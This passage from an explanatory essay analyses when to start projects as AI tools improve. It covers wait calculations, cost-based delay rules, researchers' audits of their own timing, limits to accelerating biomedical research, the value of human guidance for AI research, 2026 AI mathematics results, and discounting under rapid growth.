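- If the team starts now and never upgrades, it finishes in year 10.
- If it starts in year 3, the work takes two years and ends in year 5.
- If it starts now and upgrades in year 3, it finishes in year 4.4. By year 3 it has done three of the ten years' work, and the other seven take 1.4 years.

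Three years of early work bring the finish forward by only about seven months, because the new system could have done that work in seven months. If adapting the old work to the new system takes longer than that, the team would have done better to wait.

Suppose the same fivefold improvement is spread evenly over the three years and then continues at the same pace, so g is 0.54. Without upgrades, the best time to start is year 3.1, and the project ends in year 5.0, almost exactly when it did with the jump. A team that starts a year too early or too late finishes only three or four months later than it would have with the best start.

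An upgradable project gains much more from the smooth path. If the team starts now and always uses the latest tools, it finishes when

(e^(gT) − 1)/g = 10

which gives T = 3.45 years. The tools improve from the first day, so by year 3 the team has completed about three-quarters of the project. In the case of the sudden jump, it has completed 30%.

The table also includes a path on which tool improvement accelerates. Tools initially improve at 5% a year, and this rate rises by 15 percentage points a year. They are 2.3 times as fast as today's after 3 years and 8.4 times as fast after 5 years.

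| How tools improve | Start now, never upgrade | Best-timed start, never upgrade | Start now and upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold jump in year 3 | Year 10 | Year 5.0 (start in year 3) | Year 4.4 |
| Steady rate of 0.54 | Year 10 | Year 5.0 (start in year 3.1) | Year 3.45 |
| Accelerating from 5% a year | Year 10 | Year 6.2 (start in year 4.9) | Year 4.6 |

On the accelerating path, the 1/g rule fails if the team uses today's rate. At 5% a year, 1/g is 20 years, so under the rule a ten-year project should start at once. It would then end nearly four years later than if the team had waited until year 4.9. The rule fails in the same way before a sudden jump, when tools aren't improving at all. A team that can't upgrade therefore needs to forecast how tools will improve, as well as measure how fast they are improving now.

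A team that can upgrade doesn't need the forecast to decide when to start, because starting immediately gives the earliest finish on all three paths. Unlike the starship, a team on Earth that can't upgrade can still start now, drop the work when the jump comes, and begin again with the new system. It then finishes in year 5, the same as a team that waited.

These early starters spend more. If the team costs $1 million a year, the project costs $2 million when it starts in year 3 and $4.4 million when it starts now and switches to better tools later. The extra $2.4 million brings the result seven months sooner, which might be worthwhile for a vaccine but wasteful for a history of medieval shipping.

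### When falling costs justify delay

A second rule deals with cost directly. Suppose a project costs C today, this cost falls at rate g, the finished project brings a benefit worth b every year from then on, and money earns interest at rate r. For simplicity, assume the work takes little time.

If the owner delays by a year, they lose the benefit b. They also earn interest of rC on the money they haven't spent, and the project becomes cheaper by about gC. They should therefore start once

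b > (r + g) × C

where C is the cost at that moment. If costs aren't falling, g is zero, and the project only has to earn more than the interest on its cost. The table applies the rule to a project that costs $1 million today, with interest at 5%.

| Fall in cost | Yearly benefit needed to start now | Time to earn back the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 20 years |
| 2% a year | $70,000 | 14 years |
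| Halves every five years | $189,000 | 5 years |
| Halves every year | $743,000 | 16 months |
| Falls by three-quarters every year | $1,436,000 | 8 months |

The rate in the last row is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the combined improvement in algorithms and chips. At that rate, a project is worth starting today only if it earns back its cost within about eight months.

A project can be very profitable and still be worth delaying. Suppose a project would cost $1 million today and bring in $200,000 a year, and its cost halves every year. At 5% interest, the benefits are worth $4 million, so starting immediately yields a net gain of $3 million. Under the rule, the project should start after 1.9 years, when the cost has fallen to about $270,000. The net gain is then about $3.4 million in today's money. If the cost had stayed at $1 million, each year of delay would have reduced the net gain.

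The calculation assumes that the yearly benefit stays the same and that nobody else does the project first. A company that expects a competitor to take its customers loses more than b by waiting.

The rate g also has to describe the whole project, not just the first draft. *Seeing things through in the age of AI* estimates that AI speeds up the first draft of an essay, website or game a thousandfold, but speeds up finishing it at most twofold. A video game that would have taken three years still takes two. Once drafting takes almost no time, further improvements in drafting tools are no reason to wait.

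The same holds for costs. Suppose $700,000 of the million-dollar project is programming, whose cost halves every year, and the rest is fieldwork at a constant price. The project must then produce benefits worth $535,000 a year to justify starting immediately. If only $100,000 is programming, the threshold is $119,000 a year. With a benefit of $200,000 a year, the mostly programming project should wait about a year and a half, while the mostly fieldwork project should start now.

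### Researchers who wished they had waited

Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion about his own work. At the start of 2025, he asked whether each paper he had helped write in 2024 would have been better done later. AI was making research code much faster to write, but its ability to come up with research ideas had improved more slowly.

He thought three of the five papers had come at the right time. One showed how to extract part of a commercial language model, and there is rarely a good reason to delay disclosing a security flaw. Another was a broad survey of open problems that other researchers could use immediately. The third traced a model's refusal of harmful requests to a single direction in its internal activity, and other groups soon built on it.

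The other two papers fared worse. One described a contest in which teams attacked and defended language models. Most of the effort went into building the platform, and the findings depended on models that were soon out of date. The other tested whether AI forecasters gave consistent answers, at a time when good AI forecasters barely existed. Paleka thought a quick 15-page paper might have been better than the 56 pages he and his co-authors wrote. He concluded that half of the papers in the audit had been mistimed.

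He advises postponing any large engineering project unless there is a clear reason to do it now. He suggests assuming that coding time halves each year, then writing down why the project should happen this year rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. Good reasons include security problems, results that other researchers are waiting for, lasting skills, and evidence about today's AI systems that could inform a current policy debate. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* also recommends delaying engineering-heavy projects, although it expects later AI systems to take up some early ideas. Projects with a deadline are another exception, since help from later AI may come too late. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* thinks there are few key issues where one can be over 90% sure that AI will do a very large amount of analysis before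 the issue becomes critical.

Paleka's audit covers one year of one person's work, and he judged it himself. It also doesn't account for competition. Another group independently did much of the work on extracting a commercial model and published a week later, so his team's good timing may have brought that result forward by only a few days.

His forecast about engineering has held up well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large software projects if a computer can easily check the result. The contest platform would now take far less labour. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, concludes from a wide range of benchmarks that AI can already automate the engineering side of building today's AI systems. But he expects that, if current trends continue, AI may also replace human researchers in finding new directions.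 Someone who postpones the programming to think first could then find that the thinking would also take far less labour.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes One Useful Thing, had applied the wait calculation to AI a year earlier. He had helped design a board game that led teams through the steps of inventing a product, and a team could come up with a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. GPT-4 appeared while he was planning an improved version. He wrote a prompt that led it through the same steps on its own, and it produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. He had also spent nearly a decade on software for building teaching games, and a prompt could now replace much of it.

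Mollick suggests that anyone planning a long project estimate how much better AI will be by the end and whether the time saved would exceed the time spent waiting. He also suggests asking whether AI will do the whole task by then or change what the task is for. But he tells readers not to take the calculation too seriously, and says he wouldn't let it stop him from doing anything he wanted to do.

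### What a team loses by waiting

One of his reasons is that people learn by doing the work. Mollick could write good instructions for GPT-4 only because he had spent years learning how such games work. Paleka likewise thinks that his 2024 papers, including the mistimed ones, made him a better researcher. The wait calculation treats a team that waited three years as being as able as one that worked the whole time. If experience makes the early team more productive with the new tools, it gains more than the seven months in the example by starting early.

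Tools may also improve because people use the current ones. A commenter at Centauri Dreams recalled that in 1982 he ran a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and that an old $400 home computer could later do it in under two hours. He could have waited, but only because other people kept buying slow computers, which paid for the development of faster ones. A biologist who postpones a project won't slow AI down, but g would fall to zero if everyone who designs chips or spacecraft postponed their work.

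Early work can also show that a project is a mistake. Suppose the first year of the ten-year project is a pilot study. A team could run the pilot now, stop, and do the remaining nine years' work after the jump in year 3. It would finish in year 4.8, only slightly earlier than if it had skipped the pilot and waited, but it would know after one year whether the idea works. If it doesn't, the team has two years to find a better question before the new tools arrive. This plan also costs far less than working straight through, because the team is paid for one year before the jump instead of three.

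Uncertainty about g generally favours short commitments. Sevilla and colleagues borrow a principle from investment theory, that people who don't know what will happen shouldn't lock up their money for long, and conclude that real training runs should be shorter than their formula suggests. Someone planning a research programme can follow the same principle by dividing it into stages that each produce something useful, and deciding after each one whether to continue.

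Kennedy warned against waiting for a breakthrough. He thought overall growth was the sum of progress in many connected fields, so a discovery in one of them was unlikely to change the total much. He also thought growth was very hard to stop. As an example, he noted that the Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, yet European ships had sailed around the world within two centuries (recounted in Centauri Dreams, *Growing Our Way to Centauri*, 2006). He therefore advised travellers to plan by the known growth rate and leave when the calculation favoured it.

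His confidence in steady growth is hard to reconcile with the history of speed records, in which new technologies have repeatedly caused jumps. Steady growth may be even less likely in AI, since better AI can speed up the research that improves it. But the risk he described applies to anyone who delays a project because they expect a sudden takeoff. If the fivefold jump never comes, a team that waited for it until year 3 will finish in year 13.

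Waiting is justified only if the jump is fairly likely. If the jump comes in year 3 with probability p and otherwise never comes, a team that waits finishes on average in year 13 − 8p. A team that starts now and can't change course finishes in year 10, so waiting gives an earlier average finish only if p is above 37.5%. If the team can start again with the new tools, waiting never gives an earlier finish. At a 20% chance of the jump, the average finish is year 11.4 for a team that waits and year 9 for a team that starts now and is willing to start again.

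## The returns to slow research

In the wait calculation, better tools can speed up every part of a project. This is often untrue of slow research, which needs many years of thought, data or training before it produces useful results. Some of the time goes on effort, such as reading, programming or looking for a proof, much of which AI can take over. The rest is calendar time, such as the wait for a study's subjects to grow old, which more workers can't shorten.

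### Effort and calendar time

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues separate the two with a short formula:

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration) + non-compressible time

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of intellectual work, 9 months of laboratory work, and 3 months in which cells or animals have to grow. They suppose that very advanced AI does the intellectual work 100 times as fast and the laboratory work 25 times as fast, based on the largest speed-ups reported for single tasks. The project then takes 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months. Growing time rises from 8% of the project to 83%, so even infinitely fast AI could save only another two and a half weeks.

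They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about these speed-ups, and nearly all thought them too high for designing and running experiments. The group was tiny and answered in 2025, when AI was much weaker. But one researcher pointed out that measuring a treatment's effect after three months takes three months, a limit that better AI won't remove.

Early work on the two kinds of research therefore has very different returns. Suppose that a sudden jump in year 3 makes intellectual work 100 times as fast, and that two twelve-year projects could start now. One is pure theory. Starting it now brings the result forward by only 11 days, because after the jump AI could do the first three years of work in that time. The other project follows a group of people for ten years, with a year of planning before and a year of analysis after. It ends in year 11 if the team starts now and in year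 13 if the team waits for the jump, so starting now saves two years.

If the same hundredfold improvement comes smoothly over the three years, the theory project is finished in just under two years. The ten-year study ends in year 10.6, only five months earlier than with the jump. The shape of takeoff therefore matters a great deal for research that is slow because it is hard, but very little for research that has to wait for what it studies to happen.

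Most research on ageing consists of collecting data about very slow processes, and AI will need that data too. This work is therefore still useful, although a commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* notes that many people expect AI to solve ageing and so see no point in humans researching it. The main danger is that a team records the wrong things for ten years. In a smooth takeoff, the team can add new measurements as AI suggests them. After a sudden jump, it may learn that its first three years of data lack a crucial measurement, so it makes sense to freeze blood samples and keep raw data that someone can re-examine later.

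Clinical trials can be sped up only in part. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could find suitable patients by searching health records, and could reject drugs that would probably fail. Neither shortens the time it takes to see whether treated patients relapse. A sudden takeoff could also produce many promising drugs at once, all competing for the same hospitals and volunteers. Hospitals that had already expanded their capacity for trials would then be especially valuable.

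Institutional procedures account for some of the calendar time that research takes. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each review. People could shorten these waits by changing the rules, but that also takes time. A smooth takeoff would let them adjust the rules as the backlog grew, whereas a sudden one would produce a large number of results while the old procedures were still in place.

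Ideas also spread slowly. All eight biomedical researchers rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Mathematicians already have a similar problem absorbing new results. The mathematician Terence Tao warns in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that proofs may arrive faster than people can review them. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, runs to about 17 million lines of code, and a computer had checked every line before any person understood the argument.

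AI systems can build on a proof that no human has read, so slow human reading needn't delay further work by AI. But it does delay anything that people have to carry out or approve themselves, such as a change in how doctors treat a disease.

### Work that adds and work that guides

When AI can take over research, the value of people's earlier work depends on how it combines with what AI does later. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, contrasts two models of this in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. In the additive model, solving a problem takes a fixed amount of research, of which people do a little and AI does most. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI's work, so the better they understand the problem, the more productive all of that work is.

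Suppose a later AI programme needs 100 units of work and completes 50 a year, so it takes two years. If people finish three of the units beforehand, which might take them three years, they save 3/50 of a year, or about three weeks. If they instead have an insight that makes the programme 20% more productive, it completes 60 units a year and takes 20 months, which saves four months.

The table shows the effect of faster AI. The last two columns cover a different case, in which useful work is unlimited and the outcome is measured by how much of it AI has completed after one year.

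| AI's pace, in units a year | Time saved by three early units | Time saved by the 20% insight | Extra work after a year from three early units | Extra work after a year from the insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 weeks | 4 months | 3 | 10 |
| 500 | 2 days | 12 days | 3 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 5 hours | 29 hours | 3 | 1,000 |

As AI improves, guidance becomes more valuable only if there is more useful work than AI can finish in time. On a single problem of fixed size, even an excellent insight saves a very fast AI only hours.

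The four-month saving also assumes that AI would not find the same insight itself. If AI would have found it three months into the programme, getting it from people at the start avoids only three months of work at the slower pace, and the programme ends just two weeks earlier. Three units of routine work would save more time.

Gietelink Oldenziel thinks each bit of understanding that people build now could be worth ten times as much once AI does most of the research, but he has no measurement to support the figure. A commenter on his post doubts that human supervision will limit research for long. The commenter expects the harder problem to be trusting powerful AI enough to use it at all, and notes that better methods of checking AI would help with every research question at once. Another reader finds language models useful only for questions he can almost answer himself, because only then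 can he tell a good answer from a convincing wrong one. His experience supports the guiding model for present systems, though he isn't sure it will stay true.

### Nesov's case for unfinished agendas

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* applies the idea of guidance to research that people have no hope of finishing. Some theoretical branches of the work on aligning AI with what people intend, such as decision theory, might need decades of human effort before they were of any practical use. If powerful AI arrives in a few years, it seems a waste to start on them.

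Nesov replies that AI could take over the unfinished work. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct the AI's work on it, and they can't ask for work on an approach nobody has thought of. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory gives them something to hand over. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study, which is unwise if they don't yet know whether it shares their aims. His argument applies most strongly when powerful AI is near, because people will then finish hardly any theoretical research on their own, so it doesn't depend on a slow takeoff.

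One of the commenters who objected accepts that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guesses that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. They add that researchers could instead study existing AI systems or work on policy. They also fear that a mistaken theory could do harm by leading AI in the wrong direction, and suspect that theorists like the argument because it justifies continuing their work.

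The guess of a factor of ten is not absurd. In the 100-unit programme example, an insight's value fell by a factor of eight, from four months to two weeks, once AI could find it in three months. Whether Nesov is right about a particular theory depends mostly on how long AI would take to find it.

Someone also has to give the AI the work. One reader of Nesov's post pointed out that AI companies will control most of the computing power, so a theory their leaders don't respect may never get any. Another replied that outsiders can rent nearly the same models and pursue whatever they like. Later events favour the first reader. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI used a non-public internal model to produce the 372 mathematical results it released in October. Outsiders could not have used that model for their own research.

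### Evidence from the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the best test so far of whether AI finds ideas unaided. According to OpenAI, almost all of the 372 results, which either settled open problems or made substantial progress on them, came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that in May an ordinary question to a chatbot was enough to settle a geometry conjecture that people had worked on for 80 years. So AI can often go from the statement of a problem to a proof without anyone supplying the key idea, although a list of successes doesn't give a success rate.

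The Kakeya conjecture is a less favorable example for the value of earlier human work. It concerns how small a region can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it. Quanta Magazine's *'Once in a Century' Proof Settles Math's Kakeya Conjecture* reported in March 2025 that Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional version, which mathematicians had struggled with for about 50 years. About 19 months later, in October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in all dimensions, which made the human theorem a special case.

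The model did this by proving a stronger statement, the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. According to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, which suggests that the model did more than extend Wang and Zahl's argument. If so, their proof probably made the general result arrive only slightly sooner, much like the three early units in the example.

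Other human work on the problem kept more of its value. Christopher Sogge formulated the local smoothing conjecture in 1991, and mathematicians later showed that it implies Kakeya. This work identified the statement most worth proving and what would follow from it. The three-dimensional proof also gave mathematicians 19 months to use its new methods on related problems, and that benefit didn't depend on what AI did afterward.

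The Yang–Mills proof drew more directly on earlier human research. Yang–Mills theory describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and for decades nobody could show that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed OpenAI's proof that it does. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues write that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". That work was worth more to science than to the people who did it, which may discourage others from starting similar work.

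The committee's knowledge was useful too. A computer could confirm that the formal proof was valid, but not that the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The first version was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the reviewers had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They could do this only because they had spent much of their careers learning what a correct answer would have to look like.

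The clearest case of guidance comes from elliptic curves, equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The rank of such a curve is the number of independent families of solutions in fractions, and mathematicians compete to find curves of high rank. In 2006 Noam Elkies discovered that slicing a particular surface in the right way produces them, and found a curve of rank at least 28. The record did not reach 29 until 2024. In August 2026 two Anthropic employees announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and by November the record was 32. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to do a search that had taken mathematicians years.

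Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new records rely on Elkies's technique. The technique had produced two records in 18 years, and it became far more productive once AI could help search roughly ten billion billion curves. Since August, Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist prominent in the AI-assisted search, has also found several other surfaces that work as well. But neither people nor AI systems seem to have produced the new idea that would settle whether ranks have an upper limit.

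None of these cases can show what AI would have done without the earlier work, because the models had learned from the published literature. AI might have found Elkies's surface within a week if he hadn't. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on mathematics from before 2006 and have it look for high-rank curves. For now, the record of 2026 is good evidence that AI can replace partial progress towards a precisely stated theorem, but much weaker evidence that it can replace ideas that change how people search, or the choice of what to prove.

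This difference matters for Nesov's argument. Mathematicians gave AI exact statements and a way to check answers automatically, but in AI alignment theory people often can't yet say what would count as a solution. Success on Kakeya therefore doesn't imply that AI could soon handle such questions without human work, and a partial theory that turns a vague worry into a precise problem may be very valuable. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post recommends this kind of work, giving priority to problems where a few years of effort could make it easy for AI to speed up progress. A researcher who already has a precise problem and is working on the proof has less reason to expect the work to last.

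### Skills as slow investments

Learning to pose problems or to judge AI's answers is also a slow investment. The longer the training, the more its value depends on the field's transition date, when AI can do the work better and more cheaply than people, and nobody knows when that will be. If that date is January 2035, a five-year doctorate begun in January 2027 is useful for three years after it ends, and a six-month course begun at the same time is useful for seven and a half. If the transition comes three years later, the doctorate's useful life doubles, while the course's rises by only 40%.

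In April 2026 the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews advised his doctoral students in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, which distinguishes three cases.

- AI does all intellectual tasks better than people. Investments in skill then have little or no return.
- AI becomes excellent at what it now does fairly well, such as coding, writing and proofs, but remains below good human performance elsewhere. The returns are then highest for scarce skills that AI lacks, which might be taste, judgement and the choice of problems.
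- AI levels off slightly above its present ability. Research still changes a great deal, and anyone who can't use the tools is at a serious disadvantage. Andrews finds this case implausible.

He advises students to plan for the second and third cases, because nothing they learn now will be worth much in the first. He recommends experimenting with the best models, learning to check their output, and going to at least two seminars a week on applied research to find out what problems people actually have.

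This reasoning is sound for a student deciding which skills to learn, because the first case, in which every skill would be worthless, gives no reason to prefer one over another. But that case does matter to someone deciding whether to spend five years on training at all, since a high chance of it lowers the expected return on the doctorate. Andrews limits his advice to students who have already decided to continue, and mentions that others recommend earning as much as possible now.

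The shape of takeoff also affects students differently from scientific projects. In a smooth takeoff, students see one skill after another lose its value and can shift their effort accordingly. A sudden takeoff could move them straight from the third case to the first in the middle of a degree. Short courses and skills that are useful in several professions offer some protection against that.

Experienced researchers have already seen part of their training lose value. In *Research in the Time of AI*, the economist paulgp (2026) admits that a newcomer with AI can now nearly match many of the hard skills he spent eight years learning after his doctorate, mostly skills of execution such as programming and statistical methods. He thinks knowing which questions matter has become more valuable because research now depends on it more. That will hold only as long as AI is worse than people at choosing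 questions, and he adds the caveat "at least not yet".

The autumn's results shocked young mathematicians. Three graduate students at MIT surveyed 268 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 69.9% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and 76.3% of those who answered about their job prospects expected AI to make a permanent post harder to get. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that 9% thought they had become more likely to stay, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

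The respondents were volunteers, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. They also reported how their chances of leaving had changed, not whether they had left. While 81% had considered changing their plans, only about 8% had decided to. On the other hand, they answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Their use of AI fits Andrews's warning about falling behind. More than half of those who used it for research disliked doing so, yet DeepTech reports that over 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, mainly because they feared that colleagues who used it would publish faster. Some have also stopped talking about unfinished work, since a listener could use AI to solve the problem first. This secrecy slows the spread of ideas among people while AI speeds up other work. It also works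 against Nesov's plan, because nobody else can give AI a research agenda that its author keeps secret.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that university departments judge candidates less by publications and more by talks, discussion and oral examinations, which test whether a person understands the subject. Their reason is that AI can now often produce a decent result within an hour. Someone whose theorem AI had overtaken would then still get credit for what they learned in proving it.

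Students who leave for other professions may be choosing sensibly, given the jobs on offer, but if many of them leave, the effects will last for years. If AI then levels off, as in Andrews's third case, departments will need most of a decade to train replacements. Even if AI keeps improving, departments may run short of people who can notice, as the Yang–Mills committee did, that a valid proof proves slightly the wrong theorem.

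## Discount rates, interest rates and investment horizons

Even if a team finishes a project at the best possible date, the value of the result depends partly on how rich people are by then, because extra income matters less to richer people. Economists use the Ramsey rule to work out how much less, and to link expected growth to interest rates.

### The Ramsey rule

Suppose people can spend one unit of income now, or lend it at interest rate r and spend e^(rt) units after t years. Impatience lowers the value they place on each later unit at a rate of ρ a year. They may also be richer by then, and each 1% rise in their consumption, c, lowers the value of an extra unit by about θ%, so that value is proportional to c^(−θ). If θ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra unit to a quarter.

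People lend more or less until the two choices are equally good:

c₀^(−θ) = e^(rt) × e^(−ρt) × c_t^(−θ)

If consumption grows at rate g, this reduces to

r = ρ + θg

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example with θ at 1 and impatience at 1%, in which the interest rate is 2% when growth is 1% and 31% when growth is 30%. If rates were lower than these, people would borrow against their future wealth, which would push rates up.

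Two further terms allow for risk:

r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ²v

Here δ is the yearly probability of human extinction. Nobody will be alive to spend loan repayments after extinction, so a 1% yearly risk adds a percentage point to the interest rate. There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease in which people who learned early that they carried the mutation were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

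The last term captures precautionary saving, and v is the variance of consumption growth. People fear a bad year more than they welcome an equally good one, so they save more when growth is uncertain, which lowers the interest rate. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the term is only 0.08 points at θ = 2. But if people are equally unsure about the lasting rate of growth, the uncertainty accumulates over time and lowers the yearly rate on a thirty-year loan by 2.4 points.

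The risk of a disaster that would leave people alive but poor lowers interest rates, because people want to lend more when a bond that still pays would be especially valuable to the survivors. The risk of extinction makes people want to lend less.

### Discount factors on the five paths

The same equation gives the discount factor, which is what one unit of benefit at date t is worth today:

discount factor = e^(−ρt) × (c_t / c₀)^(−θ)

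Growth affects the discount factor for date t only through how rich people are at that date, so the path the economy took to get there doesn't matter. The discount factor for year 30 is the same whether growth rises evenly to 15% over ten years or jumps to 15% in year 5, although the factors for earlier years differ.

The table shows the formula's results for the five growth paths if there is no impatience or risk and everyone's consumption rises in line with output.

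| Path | Income in year 30 (today = 1) | Discount factor, θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Even rise to 15% over ten years | 47 | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.00045 |
| Step up to 15% at year 10 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.0017 |
| One-off doubling at year 10 | 3.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.075 |
| Hyperbola | 3.0 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

With θ at 2, the one-off doubling cuts the value of any later benefit to a quarter of what it would have been, however late it arrives. After growth steps up to 15%, each further year of waiting reduces the value by another 26%, compared with 4% on the steady path. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy should therefore care a great deal about whether it brings a level step or a growth-rate step, even if the two look alike when they happen.

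The results also depend heavily on θ, which nobody knows well. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually choose values equivalent to a θ between 0.5 and 5. On the path where growth steps up at year 10, raising θ from 0.5 to 2 divides the value of a benefit in year 30 by about 120.

The assumption that everyone gets richer matters just as much. If AI makes the average person 25 times richer but leaves a retired clerk with the same income as now, an extra thousand dollars will be worth as much to the clerk in year 30 as it is today. Rapid growth is therefore a reason to discount future benefits only when they go to people whose incomes rise with it.

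### Benefits that grow with income

Many projects produce something whose value rises as people get richer. Suppose the benefit grows by ε% for each 1% rise in income. Its value today is then proportional to

(c_t / c₀)^(ε − θ)

A fixed sum of money has ε = 0, while a power line whose revenue keeps pace with the economy has ε = 1. If θ is also 1, growth doesn't change the value of the line's revenue. People in year 30 are 25 times richer, so each dollar matters a twenty-fifth as much to them, but the line earns 25 times as many dollars. If θ is 2, growth reduces the value of the line's revenue in year 30 to 4% of today's, and the value of a fixed sum to 0.17%. If θ is below 1, faster growth makes the line more valuable.

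An extra year of life can become more valuable as incomes rise, even when θ is 2, because it brings all the enjoyment of that year. Enjoyment rises with income, though ever more slowly. If a year of life today is worth four years' consumption, the usual formula for a year's enjoyment at θ = 2 is 5 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today. Enjoyment then rises from 4 today to 4.5 in year 30 on the steady path, and to almost 5 on the path where growth steps up to 15%. A medical advance that arrives in year 30 is therefore worth slightly more if growth takes off, while a fixed sum of money is worth only 1/180 as much as on the steady path.

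That year of life would be worth about 120 years of consumption at year-30 incomes. People that rich would give up much of their income for a little more safety. Chow and colleagues describe a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) first rises as society pursues higher consumption, then falls as a richer society spends more on survival. Research on ageing or on preventing catastrophes therefore deserves a much lower discount rate than a project that only raises income, provided that the results are still useful when they arrive.

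### Payback and obsolescence

The value of a long-lived asset depends on the discount factors for every year of its life. Suppose a dam opens today and runs for fifty years. The table shows the most it would be worth paying for it, as a multiple of its current annual revenue, with θ at 2 and no impatience.

| Path | Fixed revenue | Share of that value from the first ten years | Revenue that grows with output |
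|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% | 22 | 38% | 32 |
| Even rise to 15% over ten years | 7 | 91% | 10 |
| Step up to 15% at year 10 | 10 | 79% | 15 |
| One-off doubling at year 10 | 12 | 71% | 20 |
| Hyperbola (income becomes infinite in year 40) | 15 | 53% | 22 |

If the dam costs 14 years' revenue and its revenue is fixed, it is worth building only on the steady and hyperbolic paths. If its revenue grows with output instead, it is worth building on every path except the smooth rise to 15%. On that path, an upgradable research project gets better tools from the first day, but the dam does worse than on any of the other four paths because people start to get much richer while most of its revenue is still to come.

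Once growth reaches 15%, the interest rate in this example is 30%. A new dam with fixed revenue would then have to earn back its cost in a little over three years, compared with about 22 years at today's growth, and few dams could. Investors would favor projects that pay off quickly, which in a boom could include chip and robot factories.

Obsolescence shortens the payback period further. Suppose cheaper new equipment reduces what the owner of an old machine can charge by a fraction o each year. If the machine doesn't wear out, its owner must earn back the cost within

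1 / (r + o) years

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year as it did the year before, which gives an o of 0.30 for AI chips. The payback limit is then 2.9 years at an interest rate of 4% and 1.7 years at 30%. Moving from the lower rate to the higher one reduces the chip's value by a little over 40%, and the value of the dam with fixed revenue by 85%. Chips are therefore a safer purchase than dams for someone who expects interest rates to rise sharply, because less of a chip's value comes from distant revenue.

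Better algorithms don't make a chip obsolete in the same way, since the chip can run them too. In that respect, the chip resembles an upgradable project. Whether its owner earns more as algorithms improve depends on how much demand for AI grows as its price falls.

A dam is more likely to become obsolete suddenly, for example because AI helps to develop a much cheaper source of power. If there is a 5% chance each year that this wipes out all its revenue, the dam on the steady path is worth 11 years' revenue instead of 22, the same effect as a five-percentage-point rise in the interest rate. A power line is less exposed to this risk because it can also carry electricity from the new source.

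Some assets become scarcer as output grows. Suppose land is fixed in supply and the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 0.5. Rents then rise with the square of output, so a tenfold rise in output raises rents a hundredfold, which exactly offsets the discount at θ = 2. But land's share of income also rises tenfold. If that share is 5% now, it would reach 50%, and the shortage of land would start to slow growth.

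Chow and colleagues accept that land and raw materials could rise sharply in value if AI can replace labour but not land or raw materials, but they warn that this assumption is very uncertain. Higher interest rates and the risk of extinction would both lower prices, so land could be a poor investment even in an AI boom.

### What bond yields should show

If investors expected one of the faster paths, the Ramsey rule implies that long-term bond yields would be higher. Suppose everyone knew that growth would step up to 15% in year 10. With θ at 2, a ten-year loan would pay 4% a year after inflation, a twenty-year loan 17% and a thirty-year loan 21%. If people instead expected a one-off doubling, the yearly rate would peak at 18% on loans that end just after year 10 and fall to 9% on thirty-year loans.

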